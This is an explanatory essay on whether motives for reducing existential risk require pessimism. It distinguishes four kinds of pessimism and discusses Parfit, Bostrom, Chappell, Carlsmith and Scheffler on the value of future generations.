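# Motives for reducing existential risk, and whether they require a bleak view of the world

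## Existential risk, and four things that pessimism can mean

Existential risk is the chance that humanity dies out early, or survives but permanently loses most of its potential. The people who study it worry mainly about new technologies, above all nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced artificial intelligence. Some people work to reduce the risk for the sake of those who could live centuries from now, others for people alive today or to preserve what earlier generations built, and some because they think the world is in a dreadful state. The work can sound gloomy to outsiders, but whether it requires pessimism depends on what the pessimism is about.

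### Catastrophe, risk and the long term

Existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), compares two standard definitions of such a catastrophe. Nick Bostrom (2013) defines it as either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, if that life survives, the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" is needed because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, at the latest with the heat death of the universe. Toby Ord (2020) defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent. Ord can leave out extinction because an extinct humanity has no potential left, and he uses "humanity" as shorthand for something like "Earth-originating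 intelligent life", so worthy successors to *Homo sapiens* would count.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts these catastrophes by the world they leave behind: one without humans, one without civilisation, or one with civilisation intact but stuck in a terrible form. Greaves illustrates the loss of civilisation with a nuclear war or pandemic after which a much smaller population lives at subsistence level and never regains advanced technology. For the terrible form, she gives the example of a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently.

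"Potential" turns out to be a slippery word. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is still possible, so if potential meant the best future still open, humanity would have lost nothing. She concludes that what has collapsed is expected value: the average value of the possible futures, weighting each by its probability. Her definition then comes to roughly this. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

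E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where E is expected value as things stand, E(C) is expected value if C happened, E(X) is expected value if humanity went painlessly extinct at once, and α is a large fraction (she would accept 90%, or 50%). Suppose the future is worth 100 as things stand and 0 with extinction. A dictatorship that leaves a 1% chance of 100 and a 99% chance of 2 is worth about 3. The loss is 97, and the dictatorship counts.

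A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but may allow recovery. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has used "global catastrophic risks" more broadly, for anything that could worsen humanity's very long-term course, including extinction. One narrower definition requires the deaths of at least a tenth of everyone alive. Ord mentions it in the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast interview about his book, and says the Black Death may have met it. The plague killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people and perhaps one in ten worldwide, and civilisation did not collapse. Duration also matters. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, counts a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover.

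The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 posed an existential risk, though no catastrophe followed. According to Ord, the captain of a Soviet submarine ordered his crew to fire a nuclear torpedo at the American ships above, and the political officer agreed. The flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, was on board by chance and talked the captain down, and nobody died. President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and one in two. The existential risk was smaller, because humanity might survive such a war (Ord guesses that it would), but Greaves thinks it was plausibly far from trivial. Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six. He argues that natural causes can contribute very little of this, because a species that has lasted 2,000 centuries cannot have faced much more than a one in 1,000 chance of natural extinction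 in each.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. A donor who funds pandemic defences chiefly for the sake of people born after 2200 is acting on this view. Ord argues that an existential catastrophe is irrevocable, so nobody later gets the chance to repair it. This is his answer to the objection that future people will probably be richer and more capable than anyone now, and can look after themselves. A person can also work on existential risk without being a longtermist, because a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are alive today.

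### Reasons and motives

A justifying reason counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves anyone to act. A motive is what moves a person to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the distinction with a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity may both justify it and motivate the Chancellor to introduce it. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

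An earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reasons for Action* (2009), approaches the subject differently. In its example, Lancelot campaigns to save the rainforest to impress Guinevere, though he does not care about the rainforest and she is not impressed. His campaign may still be an excellent one to support.

A biologist who builds an early-warning system for pandemics could take Lancelot's place in the example. The system could save a great many lives, which is reason enough to build it. She may go to the laboratory on a Sunday out of dread, or because she wants standing among colleagues she admires, but neither motive makes the system less worth building. Showing that dread motivates her therefore doesn't weaken the case for her work, and showing that the case is sound doesn't establish that it is why she works. Her own account doesn't quite settle what motivates her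 either. The 2009 entry describes a vain man who picks a certain shop because it has a mirror, without this ever crossing his mind. First-person accounts of why people try to prevent catastrophe are likewise fallible evidence of their motives.

Ord separates the two in his own case. He lists several reasons to care: the people whose lives a catastrophe would cut short, the immense future it would close off, the inheritance handed down by some 10,000 generations, and the possibility that intelligent life exists nowhere else. He thinks any one of them is enough for a person who accepts it. He says the most obvious reasons are rooted in the present, but the long-term future moves him most. Even then, much depends on how the argument is put. The old version, which multiplies a tiny chance of extinction by 10<sup>30</sup> future people, always struck him as a bit of a trick, and it didn't convince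 him even though he couldn't find the faulty step.

### Four pessimisms

In *Don't despair about being a pessimist*, the philosopher Ian James Kidd asks anyone who claims to be a pessimist what they are pessimistic about, on what grounds, and what follows for how they live. When he put the first question to a friend, a self-described "uber-pessimist", the friend said absolutely everything, which Kidd found concise but unhelpful. At least four different beliefs about existential risk are called pessimism.

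*Pessimism about the present* is the belief that the world, or human life as it is now, is bad on balance. A doctor in 1820 might well have judged that the lives around her held more misery than anything else. By Ord's account, almost everyone then lived in extreme poverty, very few could read, and lives were less than half as long as they are now. But she might also have expected vaccination and schooling to fix most of this, seen no prospect of humanity dying out, and trusted people to cope with such a danger if one appeared.

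*Risk pessimism* is the belief that the chance of existential catastrophe is high. Ord holds this belief and puts the chance at one in six, but in the same Future of Life Institute interview he calls himself "really optimistic about the future we could have" if humanity survives. He also does not consider the effort to prevent catastrophe hopeless, and says the game "is ours to lose". Someone can accept his estimate and still find life wonderful.

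*Pessimism about the future* is the belief that the future, if humanity survives, will be bad on balance or far worse than it could be. It is harder to separate from risk pessimism, because an unrecoverable dystopia is itself an existential catastrophe. Anyone who expects a permanent world dictatorship is therefore both kinds of pessimist. But a man might enjoy life now, trust humanity to fend off any disaster, and expect people to live in mild comfort for a million years without ever attempting much more. He thinks the future will fall far short of what it could be, but he need not think that any event will destroy humanity's potential. Greaves makes a related point about space. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event, but never founding one hardly is, so it is natural, though not compulsory, not to call that failure a catastrophe.

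*Pessimism about success* is the belief that efforts to prevent catastrophe will probably fail. A person can love the world, expect a splendid future, and put the danger at one in 1,000 a century, yet believe that nobody can reduce that danger because it comes from something like a colossal volcanic eruption. People can also be pessimistic about a single method. Ord thought in 2020 that slowing technological progress was extremely difficult in practice and advised people not to try. He hoped instead that humanity could learn to make wiser collective decisions.

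People mix these kinds of pessimism together in conversation. The forum post *On positivity given x-risks* describes how talk of existential risk sounds from outside, with many dangers, too little coordination and attempts that border on futility, and sums this up as "doom". That combines risk pessimism with pessimism about success, and neither belief bears on whether life is good. The post also grants that fear "creates urgency that drives action", which is a remark about motive, and a person can feel that fear while being pessimistic only about the odds.

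Despair is yet another thing. In philosophy, "pessimism" names a tradition, which Open for Debate's *Being pluralistic about philosophical pessimism (Part 1)* (2025), a post on a Cardiff University blog, defines by two judgements, that the human condition is bad and that human agency has little prospect of improving it. The definition excludes despair, because some pessimists are merely sad or resigned, and it also excludes the expectation that things will get worse. A philosophical pessimist of this kind is pessimistic about the present and the future, and may have no opinion on how likely extinction is.

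### What "good on balance" means

Lives are good on balance if their existing is better than there being no such lives. People often answer a different question, such as whether life is better than it used to be or as good as it could be. On a well-being scale where zero marks a life neither better nor worse than none, a rise in the average from −20 to −5 would be a large improvement, but life would still be bad on balance. If the average were 30 when 90 was possible, humanity would be falling far short of its potential, but life would still be good on balance. Longer lifespans, wider literacy and the decline of extreme poverty are strong evidence that life has improved, but they do not by themselves show whether the average is above or below zero.

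Greaves measures the value of humanity's future as a whole by what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly, which is the E − E(X) in her definition. This value includes effects on other creatures, and some writers hold that humans harm animals so much that early extinction would be an improvement even if human lives are good. Her definition depends on their being wrong, because if E − E(X) is zero or less, the measure no longer picks out disasters, as Greaves acknowledges, and "existential catastrophe" would need a different one. Philosophers also disagree about whether good lives that never begin are a loss at all. They are a loss on the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in them, but on the neutrality intuition, creating a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse.

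### The bare case for prevention

Any case for preventing a catastrophe requires something worth keeping or bringing about, a threat to it, and a way to lower the threat. The four kinds of pessimism affect different parts of this case. A low view of the present or of the future weakens the claim that there is something worth protecting, though a low view of the present does so only if the person hopes to protect the present. Risk pessimism strengthens the claim that there is a threat, while pessimism about success weakens the claim that the threat can be lowered.

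So risk pessimism is the only one of the four that directly supports the case for reducing existential risk, and it is a belief about danger. Fitting a smoke alarm doesn't imply a low opinion of the house. A family that loves its house has a reason to fit one because a fire could destroy something they treasure, and the more they treasure it, the stronger that reason is. A neighbour who thinks his own house is a wreck and plans to demolish it has little reason to protect the building, but he would still want an alarm while his children sleep there. A landlord might fit one because an inspection is due.

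Ord reasons about humanity much as the family does about the house. He says some people find the story of human progress cheerful and the worry about existential risk gloomy, and so suppose that the two conflict. He thinks they go together, because the very good future that the trends point towards is what makes survival matter so much. If every trend pointed to an inevitably dreary future with hardly any value in it, he "wouldn't be that concerned about existential risk".

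A motive for this work may depend on each of the four kinds of pessimism, be compatible with it, or be undermined by it. A motive depends on a belief if it would make no sense without it, and is undermined by a belief that would make acting pointless. Ord's concern for the long-term future is compatible with a low view of the present, but would be undermined by the conviction that the future will be dreary whatever anyone does. It depends on the danger being real, but perhaps not on the danger being high, since even a small chance may be worth lowering when enough is at stake. The answers would be different for someone motivated only by present misery, who might struggle to fit good news about the present into their reasons for acting.

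## Parfit's two wars: preventing extinction for the people who could live later

Some people try to prevent human extinction for the sake of people who may never exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for doing so in the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asks which of the two differences is greater. He thinks most people would choose the difference between peace and the first war, but he believes the difference between the two wars is very much greater.

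If only deaths count, most people are right. Of the eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more, so the first step would be 99 times as large. Parfit counts the history that each war leaves possible. Survivors of the first war could continue human history, which the second would end. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that billion years were a day, 6,000 years of civilisation would last about half a second.

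The comparison depends on the survivors recovering. If they never rebuilt civilisation, as in Greaves's example, the first war would already have caused most of the loss.

Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would point to all the happiness that extinction would prevent. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would mind extinction because the highest achievements in these areas are still to come. Parfit thought non-religious ethics might have the most room for progress, because many people had begun to study it systematically only in about 1960, and he ended the chapter by saying that high hopes for it were not irrational. Neither group has to think badly of the world as it was in 1984.

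### Bostrom's arithmetic

In 2013 Nick Bostrom put numbers on what extinction would cost. In a scenario he calls conservative, humanity never leaves Earth, and one billion people at a time live here for another billion years. If each lives for 100 years, the sum runs:

10<sup>9</sup> people × 10<sup>9</sup> years = 10<sup>18</sup> years of life

10<sup>18</sup> ÷ 100 = 10<sup>16</sup> lives

One millionth of one percentage point is 10<sup>−8</sup>, or one in 100 million. Cutting the risk of extinction by that much is worth 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> (100 million) lives in expectation. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) compares claims like this with an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 of bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, saving 100 million lives would cost $500 billion.

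A lot has to be true for the sum to come out this way. Some of the assumptions are about population and risk:

- Population and lifespan stay constant for ten million centuries. Thorstad points out that standard demographic models give a significant chance of a fall well below one billion.
- The cut is absolute. Going from 30% to 10% is an absolute cut of 20 percentage points, whereas a relative cut of 20% would only take a risk of 10% down to 8%. Bostrom subtracts 10<sup>−8</sup> from whatever the risk was.
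- The cut applies to the total risk over the whole billion years. Averting one catastrophe this century doesn't secure all the centuries after it, and Thorstad argues that allowing for later dangers can shrink the value enormously.
- The catastrophe leaves nothing of value behind. This is true enough of extinction, but a permanent dictatorship might leave something.
- Somebody can actually make the cut, and can tell that a given project makes it.

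The rest are about value. Future lives have to be good on balance, or there would be no gain in having more of them. Adding a good life has to make an outcome better, and by as much as saving a life does, because Bostrom compares the result with saving lives today. A life half a billion years from now has to matter as much as one now. Value has to keep adding up without limit, and a one in 100 million chance of 10<sup>16</sup> lives has to be worth the same as 100 million lives for certain. Someone could accept all of this and still deny that they must act on it, for example because they think reparations to living people come first.

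None of these assumptions is about whether life is good now. Readers can do the same sum and get 10<sup>8</sup> whether they think the world is wonderful or wretched. The present matters only as evidence about the future, so someone who thinks most lives today are bad needs some reason to expect better ones later. Whether the future will in fact be good is a separate question. The danger also doesn't have to be high, since a one-in-a-million risk is large enough for someone to cut it by one in 100 million.

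On some rival theories, adding a good life doesn't always make the outcome better. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023) describe several in *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism. On critical-level theories, a life adds value only if its well-being is above some baseline, so a future full of barely good lives wouldn't help. On the average view, which ranks outcomes by average well-being, future lives help only if they are better than the average of the others. A low opinion of the lives people have led so far makes prevention easier to support on this view, because it lowers that average, but the view doesn't require one, since future lives with a well-being of 60 would raise an average of 50 as well as an average of −10.

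### Does adding happy people make the world better?

Both of Parfit's wars kill people, so it is hard to tell how much of the horror at the second comes from the loss of future lives. A thought experiment by the philosopher Larry Temkin, which Bramble (2023) discusses in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, removes the killing. Everyone alive could take a pill that would give them a wonderful life of 120 years, but humanity would end with them. Temkin thinks it would be terrible to take the pill, even if it were better for everyone who took it. If he is right, extinction can be bad without harming anyone, and the obvious explanation is that the people who would have come later never live.

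The total view gives this explanation, but the neutrality intuition rules it out. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for that intuition is that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, connects it with the broader person-affecting intuition that, in Parfit's words, "what is bad must be bad for someone". On a person-affecting view, the pill does nothing bad, because it leaves no disappointed would-be person for whom things are worse.

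People who hold such a view can still want to prevent a nuclear war. *How Important Is Population Ethics* (2014), a post from the Uehiro Centre, an Oxford ethics institute, describes a choice between saving 100 million people from malaria, with virtual certainty, and averting a 10% chance of a war that kills everyone. About seven billion people were alive at the time, so averting the war would save 700 million lives in expectation, even without counting future people. All the main views can therefore agree on averting the war. If the chance of war were 1%, the figure would fall to 70 million, and someone who counted only present people would prevent the malaria deaths instead, while a believer in the total view would still avert the war. So the disagreement about adding lives matters most when the risk is small or expensive to reduce.

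The nonidentity problem is the main difficulty for person-affecting views. In one of Parfit's examples, a community chooses to use up its natural resources. For two centuries people live slightly better than they would have under conservation, and after that they live much worse. But a policy on that scale also changes who meets whom and when they conceive children, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. After 300 years, the two policies would very probably have led to entirely different populations. The people in the depleted world have hard lives that are still worth living, and under conservation they would never have existed. The choice was therefore bad for none of them, and a strict person-affecting view gives no grounds for condemning it.

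Parfit concluded that the right principle must concern the quality and quantity of lives, rather than what is good or bad for the people an act affects. In 1984 he hadn't found one he could accept. The total view handles the depletion case but leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. For example, a trillion people at a well-being level of 1 have a total of one trillion, which is more than the 900 billion of ten billion people at a level of 90. Parfit regretted being left without a principle, and remarked that people who decide about nuclear energy had better not hear of the problem. They would choose more wisely if they falsely believed that a risky policy was against the interests of the people it would later kill.

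The nonidentity problem doesn't show that adding happy people is good. Someone could insist that whoever is alive in 300 years should live well and still not mind whether anyone is alive then. The philosopher John Broome argues against this position. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child whose life goes moderately well, or the same child with a life that goes very well. If adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, then having no child is exactly as good as either of the other options. Those two options must then be equally good, but they aren't, because the second is better for the child. A defender of neutrality can reply that the outcomes with and without the child cannot be ranked at all. This avoids the contradiction, but it also means that a flourishing future for humanity would be no better than extinction.

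Neutrality about creating people is harder to defend when their lives would be miserable. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, considers the opposite slogan, that we are against making people miserable but not against making miserable people, which hardly anyone likes. Someone might therefore count the misery of possible people but not their happiness. But every birth carries some risk of a terrible life, and on this view the chance of a happy one does nothing to offset that risk. Having children then seems wrong in general, and extinction starts to seem good.

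### Chappell's middle position

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks the total view and strict person-affecting views are both too extreme. Someone who walks past a drowning child can't make up for it by resolving to have an extra child, although on the total view that might do just as much good. Strict person-affecting views give happy future lives no weight. On these views, if present people would be happier sterilising themselves, burning through the planet's resources and dying out, they would have no moral reason to leave a utopia behind instead.

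His hybrid view holds that we have strong reasons to care about particular people who exist already or will exist anyway, and weaker, impersonal reasons to bring further good lives into existence. The weaker reasons can still add up to something very large. If adding a good life counted for a thousandth as much as saving one, for example, Bostrom's 100 million lives would count for as much as saving 100,000. The second premise of the case for prevention therefore requires only that good lives have some positive weight, not that the total view is true. In *Puzzles for Everyone*, Chappell makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Kieran Setiya's review of William MacAskill's book on longtermism, which he says treats total utilitarianism and neutrality as the only options. MacAskill's longtermism is much weaker than total utilitarianism.

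Chappell answers three common reasons for giving future lives no value. One is the worry that if future lives had value, people would have a duty to have children. He replies that patients with kidney failure have valuable lives too, and nobody infers that the rest of us must give up a kidney. People have strong rights over their own bodies, and pregnancy makes far greater demands on a body than most good deeds do. This reply seems right, and it still allows governments to spend money on preventing extinction, since that doesn't require anyone to become pregnant.

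Others hope that neutrality will spare them the paradoxes of population ethics. If populations of different sizes can't be ranked, the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't follow, but neither does the verdict people wanted, that a small utopia is better than a vast population with barely tolerable lives. The same puzzle arises within a single life: is a short, superb life better than an immensely long one that is always just worth living? Nobody can avoid that question by denying that more good years are good for a person. Chappell suggests that whatever solves it might as well apply to populations.

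The third reason, given by Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism, is that extinction leaves nobody around to suffer from it. Chappell compares this to the ancient Epicurean argument that death can't harm you because you will not be there. Being dead isn't painful, but it can be much worse than the life you would otherwise have had, and he thinks extinction can be much worse than a flourishing future in the same sense. The analogy is incomplete, because death takes something from a person who has already lived. A defender of neutrality can agree that this is a terrible loss and still ask who the loser is when a person never lives.

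The hybrid view also shares a problem with the total view. If weak reasons keep adding up, enough possible people will outweigh any fixed number of existing people, however little weight each possible person gets. Chappell accepts something close to this. He thinks a tiny chance of averting extinction can be worth more than saving many lives for certain, provided the probability is real and not a guess. Anyone who can't accept that would have to cap the total weight of the weaker reasons, and then explain why the billionth good life adds less than the first.

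### Totals and people

Some critics object instead that this motive is concern for a total, with people brought in only to make the total bigger. In *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, Ralf Bader writes that impersonal utilitarians treat persons as "mere containers of impersonal good" and find it regrettable when some happiness lacks a person to have it. Samuel Scheffler complains more generally that philosophers rely too heavily on beneficence to explain why future generations matter.

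Bramble, a philosopher at the Australian National University, develops the point with the example of an asteroid that will destroy the Earth in 200 years. Longtermists often say that future people matter just as much as present people. They would want to deflect the asteroid so that the trillions who would otherwise never exist could live. If they cared only about people who will exist, they would have no reason to worry about those trillions. Bramble concludes that they fundamentally care about there being more happy people, and he denies that adding happy people has any value in itself.

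Bramble supports this with two cases. In the first, humanity reaches a utopia with nothing left to discover or accomplish, and everyone contentedly agrees to have no more children. Bramble sees nothing to regret in this. In the second, you own a wand that would create trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe that nobody can ever visit or contact. He thinks you do nothing bad if you put it down without using it. He suggests that people feel sad about Parfit's second war because the human story ends too soon, and that they mistake this sadness for a judgement that the world is worse. Throwing out a dead woman's treasured possessions can be sad in the same way, when she has no family or friends left to want them.

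The first case would divide the two groups Parfit expected to agree. People who care about the sciences, the arts and moral progress could accept the end of a finished utopia, because it had nothing higher left to achieve, but classical utilitarians could not. So someone can accept Parfit's verdict on the wars without believing that adding happy lives is good, if humanity still has enough left to achieve.

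The wand example is less persuasive. Waving the wand requires no sacrifice, so nobody can defend a refusal on that ground, and a person who pictured even a few of those lives in detail might well think the refusal a terrible waste. Bramble also has to deny, implausibly, that it is bad in itself to create a being who will only suffer, because he grants that if creating miserable beings were bad in itself, creating happy ones would be good in itself. He explains people's revulsion at such an act as a response to the character of anyone who would do it. But it is easier to believe that the person is dreadful because the suffering they create is dreadful.

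The best answer to the objection about totals starts with one person. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a machine that shows you in detail the life of Michael, a man you could create by giving up a pleasant afternoon walk. You see Michael as a child with his face in wet grass, then falling in love, regretting a fight for months, holding a baby, and dying old and grateful among his children. Carlsmith would not feel neutral about creating him, and says he is thinking about Michael and what Michael would care about, not the amount of goodness in the universe. He adds a version of the golden rule. If someone had given up a walk to create him, he would want to find and thank them, so he has reason to give up a walk to create Michael.

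Critics reply that creating Michael can't be better for him, because "better for" compares two conditions of the same person, and without the machine Michael has no condition. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Jeff McMahan, thinks that life could be good for Michael without being better for him than the alternative. This helps, but Bramble notes that McMahan denies that this kind of benefit is a reason to create people. Bramble reports that most longtermists seem to agree with McMahan and say that the reason is to add well-being to the world. So the objection describes how many longtermists argue, but it doesn't describe everyone who accepts the premise, because a person can think that adding good lives matters for the sake of those who would live them. Adding up lives doesn't show indifference to those people either, since vaccination charities also count lives, and nobody concludes from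 this that their staff don't care about the children.

### Looking back from the far future

Michael is one man, but the sum includes 10<sup>16</sup> people, and Carlsmith knows that such numbers put readers off. In another essay, he tries to make the whole future feel personal by asking what our descendants would think of us. He supposes that they spread through the galaxies and do profoundly good things for hundreds of billions of years. They can see that the dangers of the 21st century were real, that people could foreseeably reduce them, and that nobody else would ever have built anything comparable. Carlsmith imagines them running history backwards, like an enormous tree shrinking into a seed, until everything they love depends on some ten billion people on one planet, most of whom barely noticed.

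He then looks for the same experience in his own relation to people in the past. Seneca wrote nearly 2,000 years ago that one lifetime was too short to study the sky, and that later ages would bring hidden things to light. Reading this, Carlsmith wants to tell Seneca that he had the basic picture right. Walt Whitman wrote poems to readers a century or more ahead, and Carlsmith feels addressed by them. He hopes that people in the far future could feel something similar towards those of us who saw so early how much might follow. On this view, future people have memories, a view of us and perhaps some gratitude, and are more than a quantity that present people might increase.

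Carlsmith doesn't offer this as a forecast or an argument. He grants that the same descendants would see our vanity and wasted effort, including plans that could never have worked against catastrophes that were never coming. In worse futures, they might find our hopes naive, or there might be nobody left to look back. The exercise assumes that humanity survives and flourishes, so it may move someone who already expects a good future, but it offers no evidence to someone who doubts that the future will be good.

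Carlsmith imagines our descendants looking back on the present as a time of ignorance, folly and suffering, but also one in which life had begun to improve dramatically. He wants more people to live because he loves life as he has known it, with its friends, cities and piles of autumn leaves. He wonders whether people who feel neutral about creating happy lives tend to be lukewarm about life now, finding it a bit boring and disappointing even when they are comfortable, though he admits he has little evidence for this. If he is right, pessimism about the present would tend to weaken the motive to prevent extinction for the sake of future people, although it would not change Bostrom's calculation.

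## Scheffler's infertile world: protecting what people already love and value

Like Carlsmith, the New York University philosopher Samuel Scheffler starts from what people love now, but he doesn't need the premise that adding good lives makes the world better. In *The Afterlife*, his Berkeley lectures, Scheffler (2012) asks what would become of the things people care about if nobody came after them. He explains in *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously* that he doesn't expect to survive his own death, and that the "afterlife" he believes in is other people living on after he dies.

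### A world without births

In the doomsday scenario, you live a normal lifespan, knowing that a catastrophe will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Scheffler predicts that you would react with "profound dismay", which the London Review of Books' *After the Meteor Strike* quotes as deliberate understatement. Some of that dismay would be for your children and friends, who would die in the catastrophe.

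The infertility scenario removes that worry. Scheffler takes it from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which people can no longer have children. Everyone alive can still live a normal life. Nobody dies early, as Scheffler points out in an essay reprinted on the blog Up@dawn 2.0 (2020), so the dismay must be about the absence of new people. James describes a world of "lassitude, depression, ill-defined malaise" (quoted in a lecture handout on MIT OpenCourseWare), where even food, sex and nature lose their appeal.

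Some activities would clearly lose their point in an infertile world. A cure for cancer that took 120 years to find would come too late to help anyone. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* also lists political activism, building infrastructure and protecting the environment. More surprisingly, Scheffler thinks that art, history, theoretical physics and perhaps ordinary pleasures would seem less worthwhile too. His "afterlife conjecture" is that without the prospect of later generations, people would see less reason to do many of the things that now matter to them, and would care about them less. The philosopher Susan Wolf disagrees, and thinks people could still find enough value in the present to live worthwhile lives.

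Scheffler infers that people care about more than their own experiences, since doomsday would trouble them even if it came after their deaths. He also notes that few people would react by adding up the gains and losses, although extinction would end torture and genocide as well as love. People want what they value to last, and they hope that others will still recognise it in the future.

Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, accepts that everyone has reason to hope for later generations but doubts that this hope reveals as much about people's values as Scheffler thinks. Someone who thinks only experiences matter could still be distressed for the last generation, who would watch their projects fail and their friends die. Someone who judges everything by its consequences could regret the loss of future good. If Cholbi is right, people with very different values can share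 the wish for humanity to continue.

Scheffler's boldest conclusion is that the arrival of people we don't know matters more to us than our own survival and the survival of those we love. He reaches it by comparing the deaths of everyone now alive with an end to births. Everyone now alive will be dead before very long, and world leaders don't treat that as a crisis, but an end to births would be a catastrophe.

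### Apples and oranges

Hiller (2023) argues in *Valuing the "Afterlife"* that this comparison is a fallacy. He asks readers to imagine someone crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Having both kinds of fruit is worth 110, having either kind alone is worth 100, and having neither is worth 0, because the traveller dies. If the apples rot first, losing them reduces the value by 10, and losing the oranges afterwards reduces it by 100. The oranges then look ten times as valuable as the apples, but the result would be reversed if the oranges had rotted first.

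In Hiller's analogy, the two kinds of fruit are very long lives for present people and an unbroken succession of new generations. We have never had very long lives, and we are used to that. In the infertile world, there would be no new generations either. Their absence naturally looks like the catastrophe, but that doesn't show which of the two we value more. A fairer test would be to ask whether people would give up all future generations if everyone now alive could live for as long as humanity would otherwise have lasted. Hiller suspects that many, perhaps most, would.

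He also questions the evidence from fiction. In James's novel, people hoard goods because no younger generation will look after them in old age, which is a selfish reason for society to break down. In Alfonso Cuarón's film adaptation, a child is finally born and the factions go on fighting. Evidence from real life is mixed. Economists and psychologists find that people heavily discount benefits to later generations, but psychologists since Erik Erikson have described "generativity", a concern for those generations that often grows with age.

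Hiller seems right about the comparison, but a motive for preventing extinction doesn't depend on it. Nobody alive today can choose to live for ten thousand years, but we still have good reason to protect humanity's future. Hiller rejects a similar reply on the grounds that concern for future people may not be one of our deepest values if it would shrink were we immortal. But that concern could still be strong enough to make a mortal person spend a career on pandemic defences.

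### Four kinds of reason

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler gives four kinds of reason, apart from beneficence, to want humanity to survive and flourish. In *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2020), Meijers and Wolters review all four.

Reasons of interest come from how later people help make present lives worthwhile. A medical researcher may spend forty years on one piece of a cure that others will complete. The work makes her life better now, but much of its value depends on there being people to complete the cure.

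Scheffler's reasons of love come from an attachment to humanity itself. Someone who loves humanity is distressed at the thought of its destruction, as they would be if a friend were in danger. Meijers and Wolters think this kind of reason may underlie the others, since people would hardly devote so much of their lives to projects that outlast them if they didn't already care what happened afterwards.

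Reasons of valuation concern the other things we value that would disappear with us. Scheffler writes that "the future of humanity is the future of value", and mentions beautiful singing, hilarious jokes and warm family celebrations. Anyone who values choral singing, for example, wants choirs to exist, and choirs need people.

The last kind, reasons of reciprocity, is the hardest to accept. Future people depend on us, and Scheffler adds that we depend on them, both for the value of what we do and for our peace of mind. For example, a historian who edits medieval letters preserves them for later readers, and without those readers her work would lose much of its point. Meijers and Wolters find it unclear how this mutual dependence gives us a reason to act. "Reciprocity" also seems too strong a word, since future people never decide to do anything for us.

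All four depend on what Scheffler calls a conservative disposition to preserve and sustain the things one values. He doesn't mean political conservatism, and the disposition allows for change and new things. He distinguishes valuing something from believing that it is valuable. A woman may believe that a thousand antique rugs are valuable but value only the one that has been in her family for generations. She is upset when moths get into it, and she has a reason to repair it that she doesn't have for the others.

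Scheffler borrows part of this idea from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Suppose you could add something worth 5 to the world without destroying anything, or destroy something worth 5 to make room for something worth 10. The net gain is 5 either way, so a utilitarian should be indifferent. Cohen thinks any sane person feels some reluctance to destroy the thing that already exists.

People with these motives already value something in the world. Scheffler says that without attachments to the world as it is, it isn't clear how much reason we would have to care about humanity's survival. Someone who found nothing in human life worth keeping would therefore have no attachment-based reason to protect it. But people can value some things without having a favourable view of the world as a whole. A woman might think that most lives contain more misery than happiness and still love choral singing enough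 to want it to last. Her reason to protect humanity would come from that love rather than from her pessimism, which may outweigh it.

Scheffler's reasons also require much less than Bostrom's arithmetic does. They support an unbroken chain of flourishing generations, but Meijers and Wolters point out that these reasons do not seem to settle how large each generation should be. Someone who holds the neutrality intuition can accept Scheffler's reasons without first solving the puzzles of population ethics.

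### Is caring enough?

In *Scheffler, Samuel. Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2019), Hilary Greaves doubts that Scheffler has answered the question in his title. She objects that his reasons of love and valuation mostly describe how people already feel. They hardly help a reader who wonders why she should worry about future generations, because she can then ask why she should love humanity.

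Scheffler can reply that attachments do give people reasons. You have reasons to help your friend that a stranger doesn't have, and you don't need to work out a theory of value to have them. This is a good reply as long as the friend deserves the friendship. Meijers and Wolters likewise suspect that any explanation of why we are right to value humanity must appeal to morality.

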